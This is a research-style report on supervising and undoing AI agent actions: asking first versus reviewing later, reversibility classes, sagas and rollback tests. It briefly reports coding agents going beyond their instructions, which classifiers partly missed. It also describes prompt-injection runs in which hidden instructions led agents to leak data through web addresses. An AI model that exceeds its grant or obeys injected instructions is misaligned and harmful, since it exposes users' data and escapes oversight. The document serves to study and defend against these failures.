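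A classifier reduces the number of bad actions by predicting whether the user would object, but its prediction is not the user's consent. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Anthropic said that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once. An agent with such a classifier can work for long periods without a person deciding anything.

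#### How many actions are irreversible?

The case for reviewing actions later is stronger if nearly all of them can be undone. The best available figure for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

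The low share of irreversible actions partly reflects what people use agents for. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. The sample also counts calls instead of tasks, so a coding job with hundreds of small edits weighs far more than a booking with five steps. Anthropic could not tell whether an apparent payment was real or part of a test. An action that looked reversible to Claude may also be hard to reverse in practice, as section 6 explains.

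Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent per call, irreversible actions accumulate over a long task. If they were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would contain 0.8 of them on average. But an agent that asked only before those actions would ask once every 125 calls, which is seldom enough that a person might well read each question. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend concentrating human attention on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect other people.

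Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving every step. In the same research, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. Watching is closer to later review than to prior consent, but it lets users stop a task before all of the damage is done.

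### When is review cheaper than asking?

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. The figures in it are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's actions are wrong, and each wrong action causes a loss *L*. Asking a person first costs *a* per action and catches a share *q* of the wrong ones. Reviewing the record later costs *r* per action, finds a share *d* of the wrong ones in time and recovers a share *s* of the loss from each of those. The expected costs per action are:

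- asking: *a* + *pL*(1 − *q*)
- review: *r* + *pL*(1 − *ds*)

Review is the better choice when the attention it saves, *a* − *r*, is greater than the extra loss from acting first, *pL*(*q* − *ds*).

Suppose asking costs 0.50 euros, review costs 0.05 euros, 1 per cent of actions are wrong, *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.8. If a reviewer can recover 90 per cent of the loss (*s* = 0.9), then *ds* = 0.72, which is higher than *q*. Review then prevents more loss than asking and costs less, so it is better however large the loss is. If nothing is recoverable, review is better only when 0.45 > 0.006*L*, which means for losses under 75 euros. With these figures, review is always better once *s* reaches 0.75.

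The table shows the expected cost per action in euros. The last column is for a firm that asks first and also reviews, assuming that a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors.

| Loss from a wrong action | Ask first | Review, nothing recoverable | Review, 90% recoverable | Both, 90% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
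| 200 | 1.30 | 2.05 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 8.50 | 20.05 | 5.65 | 2.79 |

For a loss of 2,000 euros, doing both costs about half as much as review alone, even though most of the loss is recoverable. The firm can use different methods for different cases.

The assumption that people catch 60 per cent of wrong actions when asked looks too high compared with the tester study. If they catch 13.6 per cent (*q* = 0.136), reviewing unrecoverable actions afterwards is cheaper than asking beforehand for losses up to about 331 euros, instead of 75. At the 5 per cent that testers caught after 50 prompts, the limit rises to 900 euros. Review compares better only because asking now prevents so few wrong actions. For an unrecoverable loss of 900 euros, the firm would do better to make people read the prompts.

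The same doubt applies to reviewers, since someone who clicks through prompts may also skim a log. No study cited here measures how many wrong actions people find in a log. If reviewers also caught only 13.6 per cent, then even with 90 per cent recoverable, review would be the better option only for losses up to about 3,300 euros, rather than at every size of loss. Its advantage below that limit would come mainly from its low cost.

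If an automatic check before the action catches 89 per cent of wrong actions and costs no more than review, it beats review whatever the size of the loss, because review with *d* = 0.8 can never save more than 80 per cent of the loss. This comparison ignores the harmless actions the check blocks and assumes that the check catches ordinary mistakes as well as it catches clearly dangerous commands.

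The model also treats every mistake as separate. If the agent misreads its grant and places 50 orders with the wrong supplier in a week, the Friday review finds all 50, whereas a question before the first order might have prevented them all. The model also leaves out any harm from waiting for an answer, which was the whole problem in Povey's hospital. And it uses an average loss, so a firm that could survive a hundred losses of 2,000 euros but not one of 200,000 should be more cautious than this average implies.

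The calculation's most serious omission is other people's rights. *L* is a single sum that doesn't distinguish who bears the loss. When the document agent sends a client's file to the wrong address, the firm has saved 45 cents' worth of attention, but the client suffers the loss. A firm that counts only its own losses will too often review actions afterwards when it should have asked first. Including the client's losses corrects the sum, but still allows savings elsewhere to justify acting without the client's permission. The client may be entitled to decide who reads the file even if a disclosure would do no measurable harm. Data-protection and payment rules can also require consent beforehand (section 9), in which case the firm must ask even if review would be cheaper.

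## Which agent actions can be undone?

The comparison in section 5 depends heavily on how much of a loss the firm can recover. Suppose the architecture firm's agent makes three mistakes in one afternoon:

- It overwrites a private list of material prices, and the office manager copies back that morning's version. This is restoration, because the list is again exactly as it was.
- It orders the wrong ink, and the supplier takes the ink back for a fee of 12 euros. This is compensation, in which a second action offsets the first but leaves some difference.
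- It emails a client's floor plans to a rival firm. This effect is irreversible, because nothing the architects do afterwards can make the rival forget the plans.

The agent may have had permission to edit files, order ink and send email, but those permissions don't show which of these actions the firm could reverse if they were mistakes.

### What a database can roll back

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A bank transfer, for example, takes money from one account and adds it to another. If the computer fails halfway, the database restores the first balance from a log that holds the old and new values.

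Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, explained why this does not work for every action. Gray, a computer scientist then at Tandem Computers, distinguished three kinds:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, are ones the system can and must undo if the transaction fails.
- Real actions, such as dispensing cash, are ones nobody can undo.

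He illustrated the difference with a Greek myth. Theseus unwound a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur, and followed the string back out. The string was a log he could use to reverse his route, but not to undo the killing.

Even a protected action is easy to undo only until the transaction commits, when the database makes its changes permanent. After that, only a further transaction can alter the effect, as when a firm that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to bookkeeping, where accountants correct an old entry by adding a new one and never alter the original. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he said that the accountants had been right and that 25 years of work on more elaborate schemes had brought little success.

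Agents mostly work with transactions that have already committed. By the time Alder's reply reaches the purchasing agent, the order is in Alder's database and the agent can only ask Alder to cancel it. Gray's example was a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels from separate companies. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each company has completed its own, so if the customer cancels, the travel agent has to cancel every booking separately.

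Gray proposed that each step return the name and details of its compensating step, and that the system keep these in a log the user can read. If no program could compensate for a step, the compensating step might ask a person for help.

### Sagas pair each step with a compensating step

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned this into a general method for tasks that last hours or days. A database normally locks the data that a transaction uses, so a long transaction would make everyone else wait. They proposed to split the task into short transactions, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, each of which commits and releases its data. Every step except the last has a compensating step, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ₋₁. They called the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees that it will either finish the task,

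*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*

or stop after some step *j* and compensate for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose an agent arranging a site visit books a train, then a hotel, and then tries to book a surveyor. If no surveyor is available, it cancels the hotel and then the train.

A compensating step undoes the effect of the original step, but it need not return the database to its earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a seat reservation. Suppose an agent makes the 81st reservation on a flight, and five other people then book seats. Cancelling the agent's reservation should subtract one from the current total, leaving 85, because restoring the old total of 80 would leave out the five later bookings. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a range of correct compensation, from traditional undo to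 steps written for a particular application.

Sagas fit agents imperfectly. The last step of a saga needs no compensating step, because its success completes the task. But people often discover an agent's mistake only after it has finished the task, so its last step needs one too. Other people can also see and act on the intermediate results. While the agent held the hotel room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking does not help that guest.

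The compensating step may fail too. For failures caused by programming errors, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested either using a substitute program or having a person repair the fault. They admitted that relying on a person was not elegant, but thought it practical. The other party can also refuse an agent's compensating step. For example, a hotel may accept cancellations only until six in the evening.

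### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what has to be true before anyone can claim that an agent's action is fully restorable. They work at Two Much Labs in Singapore and propose a shared set of labels for agents' tools. Exact restoration has three requirements:

- Somebody has recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
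- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the recording requirement but fail the others. Suppose the agent removes the office manager while tidying the list of administrators for the firm's shared drive. The log contains the complete old list, but the manager no longer has permission to change the list and must ask another administrator to restore it.

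In another case, the agent changes the hourly rate on the firm's website from 95 euros to 59. The log holds the old rate, so the manager can restore it in seconds. If a client has already accepted an offer at 59 euros, correcting the page does not cancel the agreement.

Many audit logs fail the recording requirement as well. The eight fields in section 2 are meant to link an action to its grant, so they include the action's exact arguments (here, the new rate of 59 euros) but not the old rate. Gray's database log holds both values because it is meant for undoing changes.

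### Five classes, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in this table come from the architecture firm.

| Class | When it applies | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Read a price list | Act |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements | Edit a private file that has a version history | Act, then notify |
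| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Order ink that the firm can return for a fixed fee | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Remove a colleague's access to the drive | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Email floor plans to a rival | Never act without explicit authorization |

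The budget for R2 resembles the manager's standing grant for office supplies. R3 covers every change to access rights, even one that the agent could reverse immediately, along with changes that need someone else's help to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines different kinds of change.

The classes describe how far an action can be undone, not how much harm it does. Sending a client a birthday greeting is R4, while a mistaken payment of 50,000 euros might be R2 if the recipient has agreed to return it. A firm that used only these labels would guard the greeting more closely than the payment. Waghmare and Sufi say that the classes should not replace limits based on severity or authorization.

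#### Why the same tool can have several classes

A tool's name is often too general to classify. A database tool may accept any command, so the same tool can look up one customer's record or delete every record. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a base class for its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. The software applies the first matching rule and treats any tool it does not recognise as R4.

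These rules have to identify a form of the command known to be harmless. Checking that a database command begins with SELECT, the word for a lookup, isn't enough, because a lookup can call a function that changes data. Even a tool that searches a web page may have an option to save the results to a file. An AI assistant missed this option when it recommended R0 for one such tool.

The class also depends on the firm's set-up. Overwriting a file is irreversible if no other copy exists, but may be R1 if the firm saves the file first. Under the scheme, the firm can lower the class by declaring what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The software must receive confirmation of the copy before each call, or the action returns to the higher class. The audit record must then point to that copy.

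The software that assigns the class does not make the backup or check that it is complete. It also cannot tell whether a change has effects elsewhere. For example, if the firm's website automatically publishes everything in a folder, an edit to a file there becomes public even if a copy of the original was saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these claims on files, code, databases and browser tabs, with mixed results (see section 7).

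### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They used AI to write and check its labels, which they call drafts.

| Class | Share of the registry | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 62.1% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 5.8% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3.4% | 18 |
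| Hard to recover (R3) | 7.3% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21.5% | 115 |

More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore R4 in the registry. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate in section 5 that about 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible. The registry counts each tool once, even though an agent may read a thousand files for every email it sends, and it classifies each tool by its broadest effect.

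MCP already lets a tool's developer attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy data, and whether it reaches outside systems. For the 481 tools with usable hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes and compared the results with the classes they had assigned. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5 per cent. The hint-based class was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33.

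Some of this mismatch is inevitable because the hints cannot indicate that an action can be compensated for, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison counted as mismatches. A more practical difference is whether the agent should ask for approval first, where the hints and the registry conflict for 61 tools. Under the hints, the agent could use 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, but would need approval for 41 tools that don't require it under the registry. The comparison cannot show which source is right.

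The human review gives only weak support to the registry. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (50.7 per cent) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The review therefore mostly compares registry labels drafted with AI against ratings suggested by AI, and Sufi or a co-author had approved both.

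Agreement also varied widely between classes, which the overall rate does not show. It was high at the extremes, where 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools matched. But of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept only one at R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher class. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which are rare in the registry and hard to judge. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74 per cent.

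That result is the most worrying in the review, because the suggested policy lets an agent make a change labelled R1 and notify the principal afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it. These are two of their three requirements for restoration, so the label can't be reliable until reviewers agree on how to apply them.

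### The replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also studied 1,046 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and 1,112 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. They assigned their classes to the tools in these tests and counted the calls at which their software would have asked for approval, without running the agent again.

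Their software also tracks what has happened in a session. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data outside becomes R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The researchers also applied this rule to web page requests, which look like reading, because an attacker can have the agent put a confidential sentence into the web address and so send it to the server.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They compared their software with simpler policies, including one that requires approval before any call that writes data.

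| Policy | Attack actions that would prompt a request, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Five classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The five classes with session tracking covered all 29 attack actions, compared with 18 for the rule about writes, but approval requests rose by nine. The classes covered the 11 extra actions only because they treat web visits as possible disclosures.

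The replay is therefore better evidence for watching web requests than for the five classes. It also shows only that the software would have prompted a person for approval. Nobody knows how often a person would have refused these 29 actions, but the testers in section 5 approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### Searching for an inverse action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. A person first lists the tools in a field, such as airline bookings, and records which tool can reverse which. When the agent proposes a set of tool calls, the software works backwards through them and tries to build a sequence that would undo them all.

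Each undoing step *u* receives a score *φ*(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence that the person who made the list has in that entry. An inverse that works only under some condition also scores *w*, but scores 0 if the condition does not hold in the current data. Compensation scores *w*(1 − *w*_loss), where *w*_loss reflects what it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. With *w* = 0.9 and *w*_loss = 0.1, for example, the score is 0.81. An irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence *π* is only as good as its weakest step:

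*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), over all steps *u* in *π*

The software rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, so ten easily reversed steps cannot offset one irreversible payment. But the score doesn't depend on the number of steps. A sequence of fifty bookings that each score 0.81 would pass, although the firm might have to pay fifty cancellation fees to undo it.

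Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with six models in three fields. The agents completed tasks better in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were often worse on retail tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

In retail, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately want. A return is also a common way to compensate for a mistaken purchase, so a gate that blocks every action that can't be reversed can prevent recovery from an earlier mistake.

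Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for inverses. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed all the inverse steps that applied to airline tools, so the software refused almost every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They accept that they have not shown an advantage over blanket refusal. They also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and their software never ran an inverse sequence to see whether it worked.

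Unlike a simple refusal, the scores let a reviewer see which step blocked the action and challenge the entry behind that step. Their precision is less convincing, because people choose the weights. Two curators could disagree about whether a cancellation fee deserves 0.81 or 0.79, and the agent could make the booking under one score but not the other.

### When the user changes their mind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem, in which the user revises the instructions while the agent is still working. They use four classes:

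- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable.
- Irreversible actions, such as a settled financial transaction, have no affordable remedy.

"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the harmless class, because programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a delivery address is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the address.

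Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility", which follows almost directly from their definitions. If new instructions conflict with an action that nobody can reverse, no improvement in the model will let the agent satisfy them completely. Better tools can help, however, such as a booking service with a cancellation function.

They also measure a task's reversibility as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and from this derive a minimum number of actions that are hard to reverse in a task of a given length. That derivation seems mistaken, because an agent need not use all its tools equally. For example, an agent that only reads files has nothing to reverse, even if half its tools are irreversible.

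Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, reverses or compensates for the work from that point, and continues. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, it wasted an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent restarted from the beginning. A language model rated the quality of the results similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The tools were simulated and the researchers had provided every compensating step, whereas a real hotel might have refused the cancellation.

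The three schemes agree on simple cases but not on all of them.

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with an exact inverse | R1, if it meets all three requirements | Up to 1 | Reversible |
| Booking that the user can cancel for a fee | R2 | Reduced by the loss | Compensable |
| Removal of someone's access | R3 | Depends on the listed inverse | Depends on the available inverse |
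| Email to an outsider | R4 | 0, if listed as an outside effect | Compensable |

### Why disclosure is the hardest case

The two schemes classify email differently because they define recovery differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and they do not let a firm lower that class.

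The more sensible choice depends on what was wrong with the email. If the agent gave a client the wrong meeting time, a quick correction solves the problem. If it sent floor plans to a rival, a correction may only draw attention to them. Software that has only the tool's name cannot distinguish these emails, so R4 is the safer default.

The firm can find out what it has to repair after most mistakes, but it may not be able to after a disclosure, because it cannot inspect other people's copies or memories. If the agent shared a public link to the plans, a complete access log might show that nobody opened it before the manager removed it, which would be evidence that no outsider had seen the plans. If someone did open the link, the log cannot show whether that person saved the file, forwarded it or described it to a colleague.

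It is also hard to decide which actions count as disclosures. Moving a calendar event may send a notice to everyone invited, and editing a shared document may alert a client. Waghmare and Sufi classify such changes by how easily the principal can reverse the change itself, and ignore the notice. A reviewer who counted the notice would choose a higher class. They concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance. The boundary matters for their third requirement because an outsider learns of the change from the notice before anyone can restore the earlier state.

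Most disclosures are also what the principal wants. An agent that handles correspondence has to send information to outsiders constantly, and requiring approval for every R4 action would lead to approval fatigue (section 5). A list of approved recipients reduces the number of requests, but it doesn't restrict what the agent sends them. If the firm's outside lawyer is on the list, for example, the agent can send the lawyer another client's confidential file.

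## How does a record help to reverse an action, and what else is needed?

On Monday 5 October 2026, the office manager at the architecture firm issues version 4 of grant 12, which tells the purchasing agent to restock everything on an attached list. The manager attaches the wrong list, from a Hamburg office that the firm closed in the summer. Within three minutes, the agent orders binders worth 180 euros from Alder for delivery to Hamburg, adds the note "binders on order" to the firm's shared stock list, and emails reception at the Hamburg building to say that a parcel is coming. All three actions complied with the grant. The manager notices the mistake at 2 p.m.

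With the records described in section 2, the manager can find all three actions in a minute. But those records don't contain the earlier version of the stock list or the time when Alder will dispatch the binders.

### Revoking the grant reverses nothing

The manager should revoke version 4 straight away so that the agent stops ordering from the wrong list. Revoking it only affects later requests, so Alder still has the order and will send the binders at five o'clock unless somebody cancels it.

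Revoking too much of an agent's access can make an action harder to reverse. If the manager withdraws all of the agent's access to Alder's shop, the agent can no longer cancel the order, and a person has to do it by hand. It would be better to withdraw only the agent's permission to order and let it keep its permission to cancel for a few more days.

Knowing whether an action was authorised gives little indication of whether anyone can reverse it. If the agent emails floor plans to a rival without permission, nobody can undo the disclosure. The order for binders was authorised, but the firm can cancel it simply because it has changed its mind. A program that automatically reversed every unauthorised action would also make mistakes, because the firm may prefer to ratify some of those actions and keep the results (section 5).

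Some designs treat reversal as one possible response to a policy check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways such a check can intervene besides allowing or refusing an action: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it, or rolling back an effect that has already happened. Unlike the others, rollback works only if the software saved the right information before the action ran.

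### Seven steps for undoing a faulty grant

The manager, or a program working for the manager, can go through the following steps:

1. Select every action under the faulty grant. This means searching for grant 12, version 4, and then for any sub-agent's grant or one-off approval that cites it. A second writer's log (section 3) helps to find actions missing from the agent's own record. The manager then removes from the list any action whose result the firm wants to keep.
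2. Order the actions by dependency. The stock note and the email both rest on the order for binders. A saga undoes later steps first, because they may still be using the result of an earlier one. For example, a program often can't remove a folder until it has removed the files inside.
3. Check for later changes by others. A colleague added two lines to the stock list at 11:30, so copying back the version from before the agent's note would delete them.
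4. Check the undo window and the authority to reverse. Alder accepts free cancellations until dispatch, from anyone with access to the firm's account.
5. Apply restoration or compensation. The manager cancels the order, deletes the agent's note from the list and sends the reception a correction.
6. Verify the result. A reply that reads "cancellation received" doesn't prove that Alder cancelled anything. The manager should check the status of the order and later the refund, and make sure that the colleague's two lines are still in the list.
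7. Record the reversal as a new action. The new entry cites the original action, names the person who decided and the authority they used, and describes anything that remains different. The original entries stay as they are, as in Gray's bookkeeping.

Finishing the first four steps for all the actions before changing anything is safer, because a refusal could otherwise leave the job half done. The order of the repairs can then be flexible. Cancelling the binders does not damage the stock list, so the manager can deal with Alder first, which has the shortest deadline, and repair the list afterwards.

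If the manager cancels before dispatch, Alder refunds all 180 euros. This is still compensation rather than restoration, because Alder received the order and may have turned away another customer. After dispatch, the firm has to send the binders back, and Alder keeps a 15-euro fee and refunds 165. If the Berlin office could use the binders and valued them at 170 euros, the firm should cancel before dispatch but keep them afterwards, because the refund would then be less than the binders are worth to it, even without counting the time a return would take.

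The reversal also has to correct the running total for October. A cancellation reduces it from 180 euros to zero. After a return, the total is zero or 15 euros, depending on whether the grant counts fees towards the limit.

### Five extra fields

The eight fields in section 2 let an auditor check whether the grant covered an action, but reversing the action requires five more fields.

| Field | What it is for | Entry in this case |
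|---|---|---|
| Captured prior state | Putting back what was there | Copy of the stock list, saved just before the agent's edit |
| Inverse action | Knowing what to run | Cancel order 90417, or return it after dispatch |
| Resource version | Detecting later changes | Stock list, revision 57 after the agent's edit |
| Dependencies | Finding what else to repair, and in what order | The note and the email rest on order 90417 |
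| Deadline | Knowing how long reversal is possible | 17:00 on 5 October for a free cancellation; 14 days for a return |

Before the action runs, the software has to save a copy of the prior state, not just a hash of it, somewhere the action cannot reach.

Waghmare and Sufi ask for much the same information. They think a declaration that an action is recoverable should identify the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which it works. The table omits authority because that belongs in the grant.

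Deadlines for reversing an action are easy to misjudge because there can be several, including the expiry of the saved copy. Railway's *Backups* states that the cloud host keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Suppose an agent corrupts the data of a customer who has only monthly backups, taken every 30 days. If the latest backup was made just before the mistake, it will last another 89 days, but if it was already 30 days old, it will last only 59. Backups made after the mistake will all contain the corrupted data.

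### Does permission to order include permission to cancel?

There are good reasons to let an agent undo its own work. A person sent to buy office supplies would probably expect permission to cancel a mistaken order. An agent can cancel it in seconds, but the office manager might not see a request for approval until the order has shipped. Sagas also depend on compensating steps running when a task fails.

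However, compensation can cost money. Suppose returned orders and their fees don't count towards the monthly limit of 600 euros. The agent could then order and return the same binders ten times in October, costing the firm 150 euros without ever exceeding the limit.

The inverse can also be more dangerous than the original action. To undo the creation of a folder, the agent has to delete it, and a general permission to delete folders is much more dangerous than a permission to create them. A colleague may also have started to rely on the result. For example, someone in Hamburg might have arranged to collect the binders for a client.

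Formats for grants mostly don't allow implied permissions. Nelson's receipts list each operation, so a receipt that allows "order" does not also allow "cancel". In a chain of agents, Tallam limits each agent to the permissions that everyone above it holds and has passed on. A sub-agent that received only the permission to order therefore can't cancel, even when the need is urgent, and has to refer the cancellation to someone who can.

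The grant should therefore settle the question in advance and include a budget for compensation, like the one Waghmare and Sufi suggest for R2 actions (section 6). It might let the agent cancel or return any order it placed, unless someone has used the goods, and spend up to 15 euros per order and 30 euros per month on fees. This permission should last until the final return deadline, even if the manager revokes the permission to order. If the grant doesn't cover this, the agent should ask first.

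### What happens when someone else has changed the file?

Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways to undo an agent's work, with particular attention to changes that other people made later. In the simplest test, software edited a private text file and then tried to remove the edit. The researchers compared three policies:

- Restore the whole saved copy, whatever has happened since.
- Restore it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
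- Merge three versions (the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file) so as to remove only the agent's change.

Each policy was tested in four situations, with four variants of the text, for a total of 48 observations. For each policy and situation, all four variants gave the same result.

| Situation | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
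| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |
| No saved copy available | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit |

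Restoring the whole copy erased the other person's work in all eight observations that included a later edit. The restored file matched its original state exactly each time, so a program that checked only for a match would have reported eight successes. Verifying a reversal therefore also requires checking that later legitimate work is still there.

#### Git and SQLite

The researchers made another 32 observations with six tools, covering 16 situations with two texts each. Three of the tools work with Git, which keeps successive versions of a project's files, and three work with SQLite, a small database. When the researchers repeated the full set, they got the same results.

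One of the Git tools saves the current changes as a new version, called a commit. The registry's draft label for this tool is R1, restorable, because a soft reset command moves the project back one version without changing the files. This worked for ordinary commits, but did not fully work for a commit made during a merge, when Git was combining two lines of work. The reset restored the files and the earlier version, but not the markers showing that a merge was under way, so the next commit would lose its link to the other line of work. The R1 label therefore needs a condition, though another recovery method might still restore the markers.

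The same command had a worse result when a contributor had made a commit after the agent's. Moving back one version removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. The inverse action in a record should therefore identify a specific commit or order, never just "the last one". When the software checked before running the command whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it did not change the history.

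In SQLite, the natural way to undo the creation of a table is to drop it, which deletes the table and everything in it. This usually restored the earlier state. In one case, however, another writer had added a row before the software dropped the table. The database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the other writer's row was lost. With a check for later rows, the software left the table for a person to deal with.

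Changes to existing rows were easier to reverse safely. The database had already committed each change by the time the tool replied, so an ordinary rollback could not undo it. Instead, the software saved the old value and later ran a conditional update. For example, if the agent had changed an hourly rate from 95 euros to 59, the update would set the rate back to 95 only if it was still 59. This restored the right row even when someone had since edited another one. If someone had edited the same row, the update left the later value in place.

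A condition on the value alone can still fail. If a colleague changes 59 to 70 and then deliberately back to 59, the update will overwrite that decision. A version number that rises with each change would have revealed the colleague's edits.

#### Unsaved text in a browser

An agent that closes a browser tab may destroy a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a local web form in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from an editor with formatting did not return in any of the browsers. When the page itself saved every keystroke in the browser, the text returned in all three.

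The browsers ran under different conditions, so something other than the browser could have caused the difference. Even so, a record that lists "reopen the tab" as the inverse of closing it would be correct on some computers but not others.

All these tests used invented data on local machines, and the researchers chose the situations to test particular claims, so the results show how a reversal can fail but not how often it does. The researchers also made the changes one after another, so the tests don't show what would happen if a colleague saved the file between the check and the restoration.

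### How do agent systems undo their actions?

Leaving a file for a person to deal with protects later work but leaves the mistake in place. Brown and Patterson proposed a more ambitious method for email servers in *Undo for Operators* (2003). Their system rewinds the whole server to a time before the mistake. The operator makes the repair, and the system then replays what users had done since that time. If a user had filed a message in a folder, for example, the system files it again. Some results may differ from what the user first saw, and the system then has to explain the change.

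The method works because the system records every user's requests as well as the resulting data. An agent's action record contains only the agent's own actions, so the firm would also need a log of everyone else's edits to replay the colleague's two lines in the stock list.

Some recent agent systems include undo from the start. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), as Waghmare and Sufi describe it, applies the compensating steps of a saga to planning by several agents. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) repairs faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, *STRATUS* undoes it and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. That figure compares whole systems, so undo is only one possible reason for the difference. Undo is also easier in a cloud test environment, because the agent controls most of what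 it changes and no supplier can refuse a cancellation.

Such systems are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other information from one task to the next. It counted 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information, 88 that dealt with auditing its use, and only 27 that provided any way to roll something back.

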